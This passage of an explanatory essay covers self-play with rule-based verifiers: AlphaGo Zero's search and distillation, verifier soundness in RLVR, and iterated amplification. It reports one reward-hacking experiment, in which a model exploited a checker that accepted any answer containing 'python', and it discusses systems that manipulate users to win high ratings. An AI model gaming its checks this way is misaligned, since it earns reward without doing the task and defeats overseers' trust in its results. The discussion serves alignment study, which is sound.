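# Self-play against rule-based verifiers, from AlphaGo Zero to self-proposed reasoning tasks

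## How a program can stand in for a human judge

Self-play trains an AI system on games it plays against itself or tasks it sets itself. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. It began with random moves, saw no records of human games, and became far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Since 2025, researchers have tried the same idea on language models, which write programming puzzles or mathematical problems for themselves and practise on them.

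A self-play system needs a way to determine whether an attempt succeeded. The verifier, or checker, does this. It can be a person, a second AI model, or a rule-based verifier, which is a fixed program that applies stated rules and contains nothing learned from human judgments. In Go, a short program counts the score and determines the winner. A proof checker does the same job for formal mathematics, and a Python interpreter does it for many questions about code. Self-play with a rule-based verifier is attractive because it can run for millions of games without human supervision, but this also makes it important to get right exactly what the program checks.

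### Learning a game from wins and losses

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error using a numerical reward, without being shown the right move. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw. The player chooses moves using a policy, a function that gives the probability of each possible move in a given position. The value of a position is the reward the player can expect from there on, which with these rewards is the player's chance of winning.

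A simple learner keeps a table with one value for every position. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all the rest at 0.5, which is only a guess. The player usually moves to the position with the highest value, but occasionally it tries another move at random to find good moves that its table underrates. After each of its usual moves, it shifts the old position's value a fraction of the way, say a tenth, towards the new position's value. Suppose the player completes a line from a position valued at 0.5. That position's value rises to 0.55. When a later game passes through an earlier position that leads there, the earlier position's value rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the win also raises the values of positions near the opening.

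Go has too many positions to store in a table, so AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network to produce both the policy and the values, and searches through possible continuations. The reward still comes from a program that checks the finished board. In tic-tac-toe, that program checks eight lines and makes no errors.

### Three sources of a verdict

Few of the things people want from an AI system can be checked with a rule as simple as the one for winning tic-tac-toe. When a language model drafts a letter or answers a vague question, someone has to judge the result, but training requires thousands of judgments, and people are slow and expensive judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers therefore collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores everything else. It is one kind of learned judge,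 meaning a trained model whose verdicts come from its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, traces most of the uncertainty in this method to the human ratings, which are noisy and vary from one rater to the next.

A fixed program can score a model's answers without human raters. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on training language models, such a program always gives the same answer the same score, costs almost nothing to run, and doesn't reward an answer for sounding smooth. The handbook adds that the check has to match the goal, and acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

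An experiment with Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets us compare a fixed program with learned judges on the same question. Users write theorems and proofs as code, and Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. This checking can be slow. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64 parallel copies of Lean took about seven minutes to score the 1,024 candidate proofs in one training step. The team therefore trained models to predict Lean's verdict, and used the predictions for every proof that Lean had not finished checking after about 90 seconds.

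As training went on, the predictors accepted a growing share of wrong proofs. The best predictor accepted 17.8% of them at step 25 and 28.9% at step 250, by which point the weakest accepted 99.6%. Lean's standard cannot slip like this, because Lean does not change when the model does. Still, after one pass through the training data, the model trained with the best predictor proved 62.2% of a set of test theorems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for a model trained on Lean's verdicts alone. Lean still supplied about 43% of the verdicts in the run with the best predictor, which probably helped.

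### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer to the problem as stated, and complete if it never rejects a right one. The tic-tac-toe program is both, but most verifiers used in practice are unsound, incomplete, or both.

Test suites for code tend to be unsound, meaning they accept some incorrect programs. HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 programming problems, each with a handful of tests. Problem 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution that sorts the common elements correctly but then converts them to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order. The function still passes HumanEval's tests. One test uses the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], and Python happens to put a set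 of 2, 3 and 4 in ascending order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the function puts 8 before 1.

When Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from under ten to 764 and retested 26 models, measured success rates fell by up to 28.9%. More tests bring a suite closer to soundness, but no finite list of tests is fully sound for a function that accepts infinitely many inputs.

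A valid proof can go unrewarded if it takes too long to check. Training cannot wait indefinitely, so Milikic and colleagues gave the proof checker Lean 60 seconds per proof and withheld the reward if it had not finished. They later rechecked 870 of the proofs that had timed out, with a ten-minute limit. Lean finished 797 of them, and 463 of those (58.1%) were valid. Timeouts made up only 3.6% of all candidates, so most valid proofs were still rewarded, but those that missed out were the ones that took longest to check. Training with a 13-second limit instead lowered the share of test theorems the model proved at the first attempt from 62.4% to 59.8%.

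There is also some evidence that shorter time limits can help. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) tried limits between 5 and 30 seconds and credits the shorter ones with steering the model towards concise proofs, which it expects to carry over better to new theorems. The model wrote proofs without commentary, and in that setting its longer outputs were also more error-prone. Whether an incomplete verifier hurts may depend on whether the answers it rejects are worth learning from.

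Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key also err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, a program that compares strings of characters will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

How much do such errors matter for training? Write p for the chance that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and q for the chance that it rejects a right one. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − q and a wrong answer earns p, so the difference that the learner can learn from is 1 − p − q. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.2, 70% of the signal survives. Errors that strike at random therefore mostly slow learning down. In one study in the survey, the researchers flipped the reward on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0%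 on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with clean rewards. (Another model collapsed at 30%, so the tolerance has limits.)

Checker errors are more harmful when a model can learn to trigger them. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this flaw instead of doing the arithmetic, and its first-attempt accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. This is reward hacking, earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and it explains why a small gap in soundness can do more damage than a large gap in completeness.

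### Where the problems come from

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using automatic checks of its final answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 introduced the term, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. RLVR starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a large body of text, mostly written by people. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the training loop. The training set pairs each question with a verifier. The model produces several answers to a question, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and an update to the network makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

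A common version of the update, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the solve rate is 25%, each accepted answer scores about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts all eight, or none, every answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Useful questions are therefore those the model solves only some of the time.

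People usually supply those questions along with the answer keys or tests, which can contain mistakes. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for advanced science and mathematics questions, reports wrong keys in its source data. To filter the data, one large model solved each question and a second model compared the result with the key. About 80% of the questions passed on the first attempt and another 8% after four more attempts. A question with a correct key also fails if it is too hard for the solving model, so this kind of filter can remove some of the best questions.

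Even a flawless verifier checks only whether an answer solves the problem as stated, not whether the problem was worth setting. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction for proofs: Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement someone intended. For example, no whole number is both greater than five and smaller than three, so any claim about all such numbers is true, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Lean will also correctly accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, but that problem is of no use to a model that can already add.

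People who write problems have at least thought about what to ask, but they make mistakes. One audit of five collections of formal problems, cited by Gupta and Joshi, reported 4,833 findings, including empty and unprovable statements. When a model writes its own problems, that human judgment is missing unless the designers build in a substitute. A formal specification, which states exactly what a program must do, helps define the problem but can itself be empty or trivial.

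### Two forms of self-play

In symmetric self-play, the same player plays both sides. Its opponent is always about as strong as it is, so the games stay instructive as it improves. Every position is a problem that the player's own moves helped create, and the designers decided that such problems were worth solving when they chose the game.

In the other form, a proposer makes up tasks and a solver answers them, and one model may play both roles. The verifier checks the solver's answers, but the proposer needs its own reward. Designers commonly tie that reward to the solver's success rate, since the solver learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves. They may also add a data gate, a filter that decides which proposed tasks enter training. Neither the reward nor the gate measures whether a task is worthwhile, since a task can be hard because it is badly worded rather than deep.

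Neither form of self-play requires a program as the verifier. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes AI safety via debate, a kind of symmetric self-play in which a model learns to win arguments against a copy of itself and a human judge decides who won.

### The case for a judge without people in it

The usual reason to replace a human judge with a program is cost. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have another reason, which is to keep systems from building models of what people prefer, approve of or think. Most alignment proposals train systems on human preferences or approval. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant call for more work on systems that use neither, and so avoid building these "human models".

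"Thoughts on Human Models" argues mainly that people are less able to audit a system that has learned what people approve of. Suppose an advanced system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and experts review the plan before anyone builds it. If the system has learned a great deal about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good to the experts is decent evidence of a good plan. If it has learned what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system has learned to produce plans that look good, so the experts' judgment is no longer an independent test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who learns from past exam papers, whose score is then weaker evidence that they know the subject.

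They also worry about bugs. A programming error that makes a system pursue some abstract puzzle is bad, but an error that flips the sign of the human values represented inside a system is worse. A good psychological model of people also makes it easier to manipulate them, and if a system faithfully cares about human values, outsiders can threaten the things it cares about. Two further concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that models people, who pursue goals, might come to contain parts that pursue goals of their own. They think this last concern adds only a little risk.

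In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with the help of the model being trained. Results from this method, or from debate, might carry over if a "purely algorithmic, independent system", such as a rule-based verifier, replaced the human feedback.

Kumar and Garrabrant discuss at length the obvious objection that such a system may not be much use. Even with a superhuman theorem prover, or a machine that could build objects atom by atom, it is far from clear how to get to a good future. Most of what people want is vague, and turning it into an exact task without any model of people is hard, because explicit specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Even puzzles contain some information about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant do not call their own arguments decisive, and they mainly ask for more people to work on a neglected option.

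Hubinger's version of the idea, STEM AI, is to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internals for signs that it is thinking about anything else. He points out that such a model could not help with alignment research, because its safety depends on it never thinking about people.

A rule-based verifier only partly meets this wish. It keeps human judgments out of the reward, but a system can still learn about people from its other training data. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video. AlphaGo Zero is a very clean case because it started with only the rules of Go, whereas a pretrained language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing before the verifier checks its first answer.

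## AlphaGo Zero: search, then learn to imitate the search

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of it than the other. The versions of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016 both began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which skips that stage and gets its examples of good moves from its own search through possible continuations. A neural network learns to predict what the search will recommend, and the next search uses the improved network to recommend better moves.

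### The network

Given a position, AlphaGo Zero's network returns a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v. The list has 362 entries, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, so 0 means an even game and 0.2 means a 60% chance of winning.

The network's input is a stack of seventeen grids. Eight mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight mark the opponent's stones in those positions, and one shows whose turn it is. The input includes earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions, so the current stones alone don't always determine which moves are legal.

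### The search

The network's probabilities are only a first guess. Monte Carlo tree search improves on them by trying out continuations and keeping the results in a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for each move. For every move in the tree, the program stores a prior P, which is the probability the network gave that move, a visit count N, and Q, the average value of the positions it has reached by playing the move. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation goes like this:

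1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, does the same in the position that results, and carries on until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. The network evaluates the new position once. Its p supplies the priors for the moves available there, and its v is the result of the simulation. If the game is over in that position, the scoring rules supply the result instead.
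3. The program goes back along the path, adds one to N for every move it followed, and updates each Q to include the new result.

U is a bonus for moves that the search has not explored much:

U = k · P · √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

The constant k controls the amount of exploration. The bonus grows with the prior and shrinks as the move's visit count rises. A move with a high prior therefore gets tried early, but it keeps getting visits only if its Q stays high enough.

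Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played fast games, called rollouts, from new positions to the end and mixed their results with the network's estimate. AlphaGo Zero uses only the network's estimate, v.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has only two moves, A and B, with priors of 0.8 and 0.2. Let k be 1, and suppose the positions after A are worth 0 on average and those after B are worth 0.23.

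After four simulations, all through A, A's score is 0 + 0.8 × 2/5 = 0.32. B has no visits, so its Q is still at its starting value of 0 and its score is 0.2 × 2/1 = 0.40. The fifth simulation therefore goes to B and returns about 0.23, which keeps B's score up from then on. After 20 simulations the two moves have about ten visits each, and after 100, A has 30 and B has 70. Both moves now score about 0.26, A because of its bonus and B almost entirely because of its value. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) shows that the scores of competing moves also approach each other in real searches as the simulations add up.

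The program then turns the visits into search probabilities, π, by raising each count to the power 1/τ and dividing by the sum of the results. With the "temperature" τ at 1, π is 0.3 and 0.7. Lowering τ to 0.5 would favor the more visited move more strongly, with probabilities of about 0.16 and 0.84. In self-play, AlphaGo Zero chose its first 30 moves with τ at 1 so that the games varied, and after that always played the most visited move.

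When the game ends, a program applies the rules and returns the winner. Every position in the game then gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this loss:

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls v towards the result. If the player to move wins 60% of the games from positions that look alike to the network, the squared error is smallest when v is the average result, 0.2. The last term is a small penalty on large weights, with c set at 0.0001, to discourage the network from memorising its training data.

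The middle term is the policy loss, which measures how far p is from the search probabilities π. In the example it starts at −(0.3 × log 0.8 + 0.7 × log 0.2), or 1.19, using natural logarithms. As the network shifts its probabilities towards 0.3 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.61. It can't go lower, because 0.61 is the entropy of π. A network that put all its probability on B would have an infinite loss.

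When the loss reaches 0.61, the network gives in one evaluation the split that previously took a hundred. Because the same weights handle every position, its probabilities also change in similar positions that the program has never searched. The network has learned the search's final split, but not the lines of play that led to it or whether B is the better move. If v was wrong about the positions after B, the search was wrong too, and the network has copied the mistake. The correction has to come from z, once games that go through those positions end in defeat.

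The next search starts from the new priors. If the values stayed the same, another hundred simulations would split about 9 to 91, strengthening the preference for B again. In practice the values also change, because both sides now play differently.

### When does the loop improve play?

Two alternating steps make up this loop, which is a form of policy iteration. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement uses those estimates to produce a better policy. In AlphaGo Zero, the results of self-play games do the evaluating and the search does the improving. (Iterated amplification borrows the same alternation, with a person who consults the model in place of the search.)

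*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a policy improvement operator, which takes any policy that is not already optimal and returns one that does at least as well from every position and strictly better from at least one. Always picking the move with the highest value achieves this when the values are exact. AlphaGo Zero has only estimated values, so the same rule doesn't guarantee an improvement.

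The search fits the definition loosely. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the search concentrates visits on the moves with the highest Q, which produces a better policy as long as the values are accurate enough. It also identifies value learning as a bottleneck, because each game gives the network a new π for every move but only one independent result.

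*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) helps explain why visit counts make a sensible training target. It proves that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the policy that maximizes average Q minus a penalty for straying from the priors. The weight on the penalty falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations, so a short search stays close to the network's first guess, while a long one depends mostly on what it finds. For the example above, the exact solution is also about 0.30 and 0.70.

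The approximation is poor when the search runs few simulations. In *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network if the search does not visit every move at the root. They propose a different way of sampling moves, which matches the earlier results on Go and chess and does significantly better with small searches. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their method's guarantee of improvement as unusual among variants of tree search, which are often used as heuristics. Oren and colleagues derived an operator that trusts a move's estimated advantage less when the estimate is noisier, and it improved the Gumbel version's overall results in experiments that included chess and 9 × 9 Go.

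As a more practical safeguard, AlphaGo Zero's developers tested the new network after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best network so far, with both using full search. The new network took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. The rules of Go were therefore also used to check whether the training loop had produced a stronger player.

### The two runs

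The first run lasted about three days. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds per move, while the network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions from the most recent 500,000 games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol after several months of training. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours per player, and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

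The second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals in online games in January 2017, by 89 games to 11.

The team also compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Each program had five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating |
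|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days), with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (the 2015 version) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

These ratings come mostly from games between related programs, which can inflate rating differences. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human play. A high rating also does not rule out losing to an unusual opponent, and weak players have since found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

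### What the network did not absorb

Without search, the network plays its highest-probability move. Its Elo rating of 3,055 is close to that of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors and beat a professional. Distillation, which trains the network to imitate the search, therefore enabled it to play strongly with a single evaluation per move.

Although the network is trained to imitate the search, it is 2,130 Elo points stronger with search than without it. By the usual Elo formula, the player without search would win about one game in 200,000, a rate too low to test directly. Part of the gap is an artefact of the comparison, because the network learned to imitate searches of about 0.4 seconds, while the tournament player searched for five seconds. Another part comes from the training loop, since any improvement in the network also improves the search it is learning to imitate.

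The rest is probably skill that is hard to compress. In Go, a single misplaced stone can change the outcome of a long forced sequence. A search can follow the sequence move by move, but the network has to recognise the answer from the position. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that may run across the whole board, offer some evidence for this. AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

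The gap is smaller in simpler games. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured it in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. On a 9 × 9 board, a tree search of 800 simulations was 481 Elo points stronger than the network alone early in training, 244 points stronger about halfway through and 171 points stronger at the end. Those networks were trained with a different kind of search from AlphaZero's. For networks trained with AlphaZero's own method, the final lead was 123 points on the 9 × 9 board and 269 on a 13 × 13 board. All of these figures understate the gap somewhat, because the games began from every legal first move, and many of those openings heavily favour one side. A network therefore seems able to learn most of what a search finds on a small board, and less of it as the game gets bigger.

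In AlphaGo Zero, the network with search was always stronger than the network alone. This matters for anyone who hopes to use a similar loop to train a fast model to match the skill of a slow process.

### Compared with learning from human games

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from KGS, an online Go server. It improved faster at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

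The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. In a separate set of professional games, its top choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days and 51.3% after 40 days. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network. (The paper's main text reverses this result, but these figures are from its results table.) Predicting human moves and playing well are evidently different skills, at least above a certain level.

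AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. It found several common corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that were previously unknown. In DeepMind's announcement of the result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge.

The match with AlphaGo Master bears on that claim more directly, because Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but began from human games. Master finished 327 Elo points behind, which is consistent with the idea that human examples limited it. But Master also used hand-designed input features and rollouts, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. The experiment does show that human games weren't necessary.

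### What the rules supplied and what people supplied

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that the program uses. The rules supply three things:

- the legal moves in each position
- the position that follows from each move
- the end of the game and its final score.

A game ends when both players pass or after 722 moves. Self-play games used the Tromp-Taylor scoring rules, which are precise enough for a program to score any final board. Human scoring rules do not clearly define a result if play stops before the boundaries of each side's territory are settled. Tournament and evaluation games used Chinese rules, so even in Go, the verifier used in training differed slightly from the one that decided the matches.

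AlphaGo Zero also saved computation by resigning games when its search estimated that it was clearly losing. The results of those games therefore depended on a learned estimate instead of the final score under the rules. To limit errors, the team played 10% of games to the end regardless and used them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would give up a game the program could have won.

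People supplied the rest, starting with the choice of game. They matched the network's input to the board's grid and gave it eight versions of each position to learn from, since rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. They took the network's "residual" structure from image recognition. When the team trained four designs on the same self-play games, this structure added more than 600 Elo points over the older one, and combining p and v in a single network added about another 600. They also tuned the search constants with an automatic optimiser, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. Finally, they mixed random noise into the priors at the root of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the program might try any legal move.

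None of this gives the program information about which moves are good, so the paper's title is fair in that sense. But people still contributed a lot, and much of their work went into making a clean set of rules usable for learning.

The evenly matched opponent matters too. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* notes that programs of this type may stop improving on single-player tasks when the network can't predict the outcome well enough to guide the search. One remedy is to reward the program only when it beats its own past results, which turns the task into a contest.

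### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, independently developed nearly the same algorithm, which they call expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. The "expert" is a slow, strong tree search, and the "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to imitate it. The network then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger in the next round.

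They tested the method on 9 × 9 Hex. Black tries to connect the top and bottom of the board, White tries to connect the left and right, and exactly one of them succeeds, so a program can easily determine the winner. They first tested the imitation step separately. They labelled 100,000 positions with an ordinary tree search of 10,000 simulations per move, then trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the full distribution of visits. The two networks had similar error rates in predicting the chosen move (47.0% and 47.7%), but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, their visit counts are close, so training on visits penalizes confusing them only slightly and gives more weight to positions where the choice matters.

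With three more batches of 100,000 positions, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from. Distillation had completely closed the gap between the network and the search, though the expert was a plain search with no network to guide it. When the team then used the network to guide the search, it won 97% of games against the plain search, whereas doubling the plain search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56%.

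Starting with no knowledge beyond the rules, the full loop produced a player that beat MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. The new player won 75.3% of games when both sides used 10,000 simulations per move, 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move. A newer and considerably stronger version of MoHex was not available for testing. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues later reported beating that version on the 9 × 9 board, using a form of expert iteration that searches without building a tree.

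Anthony, Tian and Barber used about 100,000 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero, kept rollouts, and found no need to test each new network before adopting it. They also compared their loop, expert iteration, with a standard reinforcement learning method that starts from the same network and adjusts it directly from wins and losses. Expert iteration learned faster and more steadily, they suggest because a search considers several replies to each move, so its plans don't become fitted to one particular opponent. Two teams got strong results from the same idea with very different amounts of computation, which is good evidence that the idea was the main reason for their success.

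### AlphaZero and MuZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero two months later, extending the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero allows for draws, does not use the symmetries of the board, and updates one network continually instead of testing each new one. Its search settings were the same for all three games, except for the amount of noise. In 100-game matches, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, the shogi program Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero with 60 wins and 40 losses.

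*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator inside the search tree with a learned model. The model predicts the value, the move probabilities and any immediate reward after an imagined sequence of moves, so the search no longer needs the rules to determine which position follows a move, which moves are legal further down the tree, or when an imagined game has ended. MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and set a record average score on 57 Atari games. But the rules still supply the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each real game.

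## Iterated amplification: what was borrowed from AlphaGo Zero

On 19 October 2017, the week DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, posted a proposal to use its training loop for tasks that have no rules to decide a winner. He reposted it in 2019 as *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. People now usually call the scheme iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification.

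Iterated amplification starts with a weak policy, A, which answers questions quickly but not very well. A person who makes many calls to A and organises them sensibly can get a better answer than a single call gives. To compare two plans for a city's transit system, for instance, the person might have one copy of A estimate the construction costs and another look for districts that would lose service, then weigh the results. Christiano calls this step amplification. The next step, distillation, trains A to predict in one call what the person and the copies concluded together. The person then repeats the process with copies of the improved A and gets better answers, which A learns to predict in turn.

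Besides breaking up questions, Christiano suggests amplifying a policy by calling it many times to edit a workspace of notes, which amounts to thinking for longer.

### How the parts correspond

| | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | The network's move probabilities and value, p and v | A |
| Amplification | Tree search, which consults the network up to 1,600 times per move | A person who consults many copies of A |
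| Distillation | Training p to match the search's choices | Training A to match the combined answer |
| Outside verdict | The rules, at the end of each game | None |

Christiano's post incorrectly describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as tree search plus a rollout to see who wins. Only the earlier versions of AlphaGo used rollouts. The error matters a little for the analogy because it puts the check against reality inside the amplification step. In AlphaGo Zero, that check comes mostly from training v to predict the results of finished games, and iterated amplification has no such results to train A on.

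### An improvement operator in place of a reward

When nobody can specify an exact reward, developers often train on a proxy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and may correlate with long-term benefit to society. But a system that maximises it might maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

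Christiano saw in AlphaGo Zero another route to a strong aligned policy. AlphaGo Zero's search is a policy improvement operator, and training applies it repeatedly, moving toward a fixed point where the search no longer changes what the network recommends. If someone found an operator that made a policy more capable while keeping it aligned with what people want, the same loop would turn a weak aligned policy into a strong aligned one without anyone having to specify a reward.

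The contrast between operators and rewards is less sharp than it sounds, because AlphaGo Zero's search improves play using values learned from won and lost games, so it still depends on reward indirectly. Reaching a fixed point also doesn't prove that the policy is good. In the earlier example with two moves, if the network gave the better move, B, a probability of exactly zero, B's exploration bonus would also be zero. The search would never try B, and the network and search would both keep favoring the worse move. AlphaGo Zero prevents this by adding random noise to its priors. A scheme for answering questions would need similar protection against blind spots that the person and A share.

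### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five algorithmic puzzles. In each puzzle, a model received a set of facts and answered questions about them. A hand-written program, rather than a person, split each question into smaller ones and combined the answers.

| Puzzle | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of the same shuffle? | Two questions with about half as many rounds | 7,000 |
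| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable in a list of definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the two variables it uses | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
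| Wildcard search | What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

To find where an item ends up after 13 rounds of a shuffle, the program asks X where the item is after six rounds, asks where an item in that place would be after six more, and looks up the last round in the facts. X answers all the sub-questions except "primitive" ones, such as a single round of the shuffle, for which the program receives the correct answer directly.

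Since a real person's time would be scarce, the team also trained a second network to imitate the splitting program from recorded examples. That network, working with X, produced the answers that X then learned to predict.

At the start X answers at random, so its sub-answers are useless. But the program can work out two or three rounds of a shuffle by lookup alone, so X soon has correct answers of that length to learn from. Once X has learned them, the program can use X to handle four to seven rounds, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63. The puzzles also grew, from 8 items to 64, whenever X could predict at least 85% of its current training answers. X always lagged slightly behind the amplified system. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down, because each of its answers depended on several of X's.

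For comparison, the team trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on correct answers. Iterated amplification learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, and used about twice the computation per question. It needed only the thousands of splitting examples in the table, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

This is good evidence that the loop can be stable, because no one told X whether its answers to the harder questions were right, and its mistakes did not compound. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it is not evidence that people can split up real problems. The hand-written programs were reliable, and some also did a little checking. For shortest paths, the program tests whether the first step X proposes leads directly from x, and returns a question mark if it doesn't. This check against the graph caught some of X's mistakes,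 somewhat as a check against the rules of Go would.

### The grounding objection

In the comments on Christiano's 2019 repost, Charlie Steiner argued that tree search works as amplification because "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Steiner had misread what the "tree" was in Christiano's scheme and later withdrew that part of the argument. Christiano still agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said that this partly motivated the 2018 experiments.

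Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked whether A is also grounded, since eventually the person has no A to consult and must answer unaided. Steiner replied that this is true when collecting training data, but that a difference remains during amplification. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, and that gives a signal that A never gets.

I think Steiner is right about this, and the difference is in where correct information enters.

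AlphaGo Zero gets feedback on correctness from the result of every finished game, whereas in iterated amplification this feedback comes only from questions the person can answer alone and reaches harder questions one level at a time. If the model A gets a hard question wrong, only better answers to the easier questions beneath it can correct the mistake, and there is no rule-based verifier to check whether they have.

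### How errors add up

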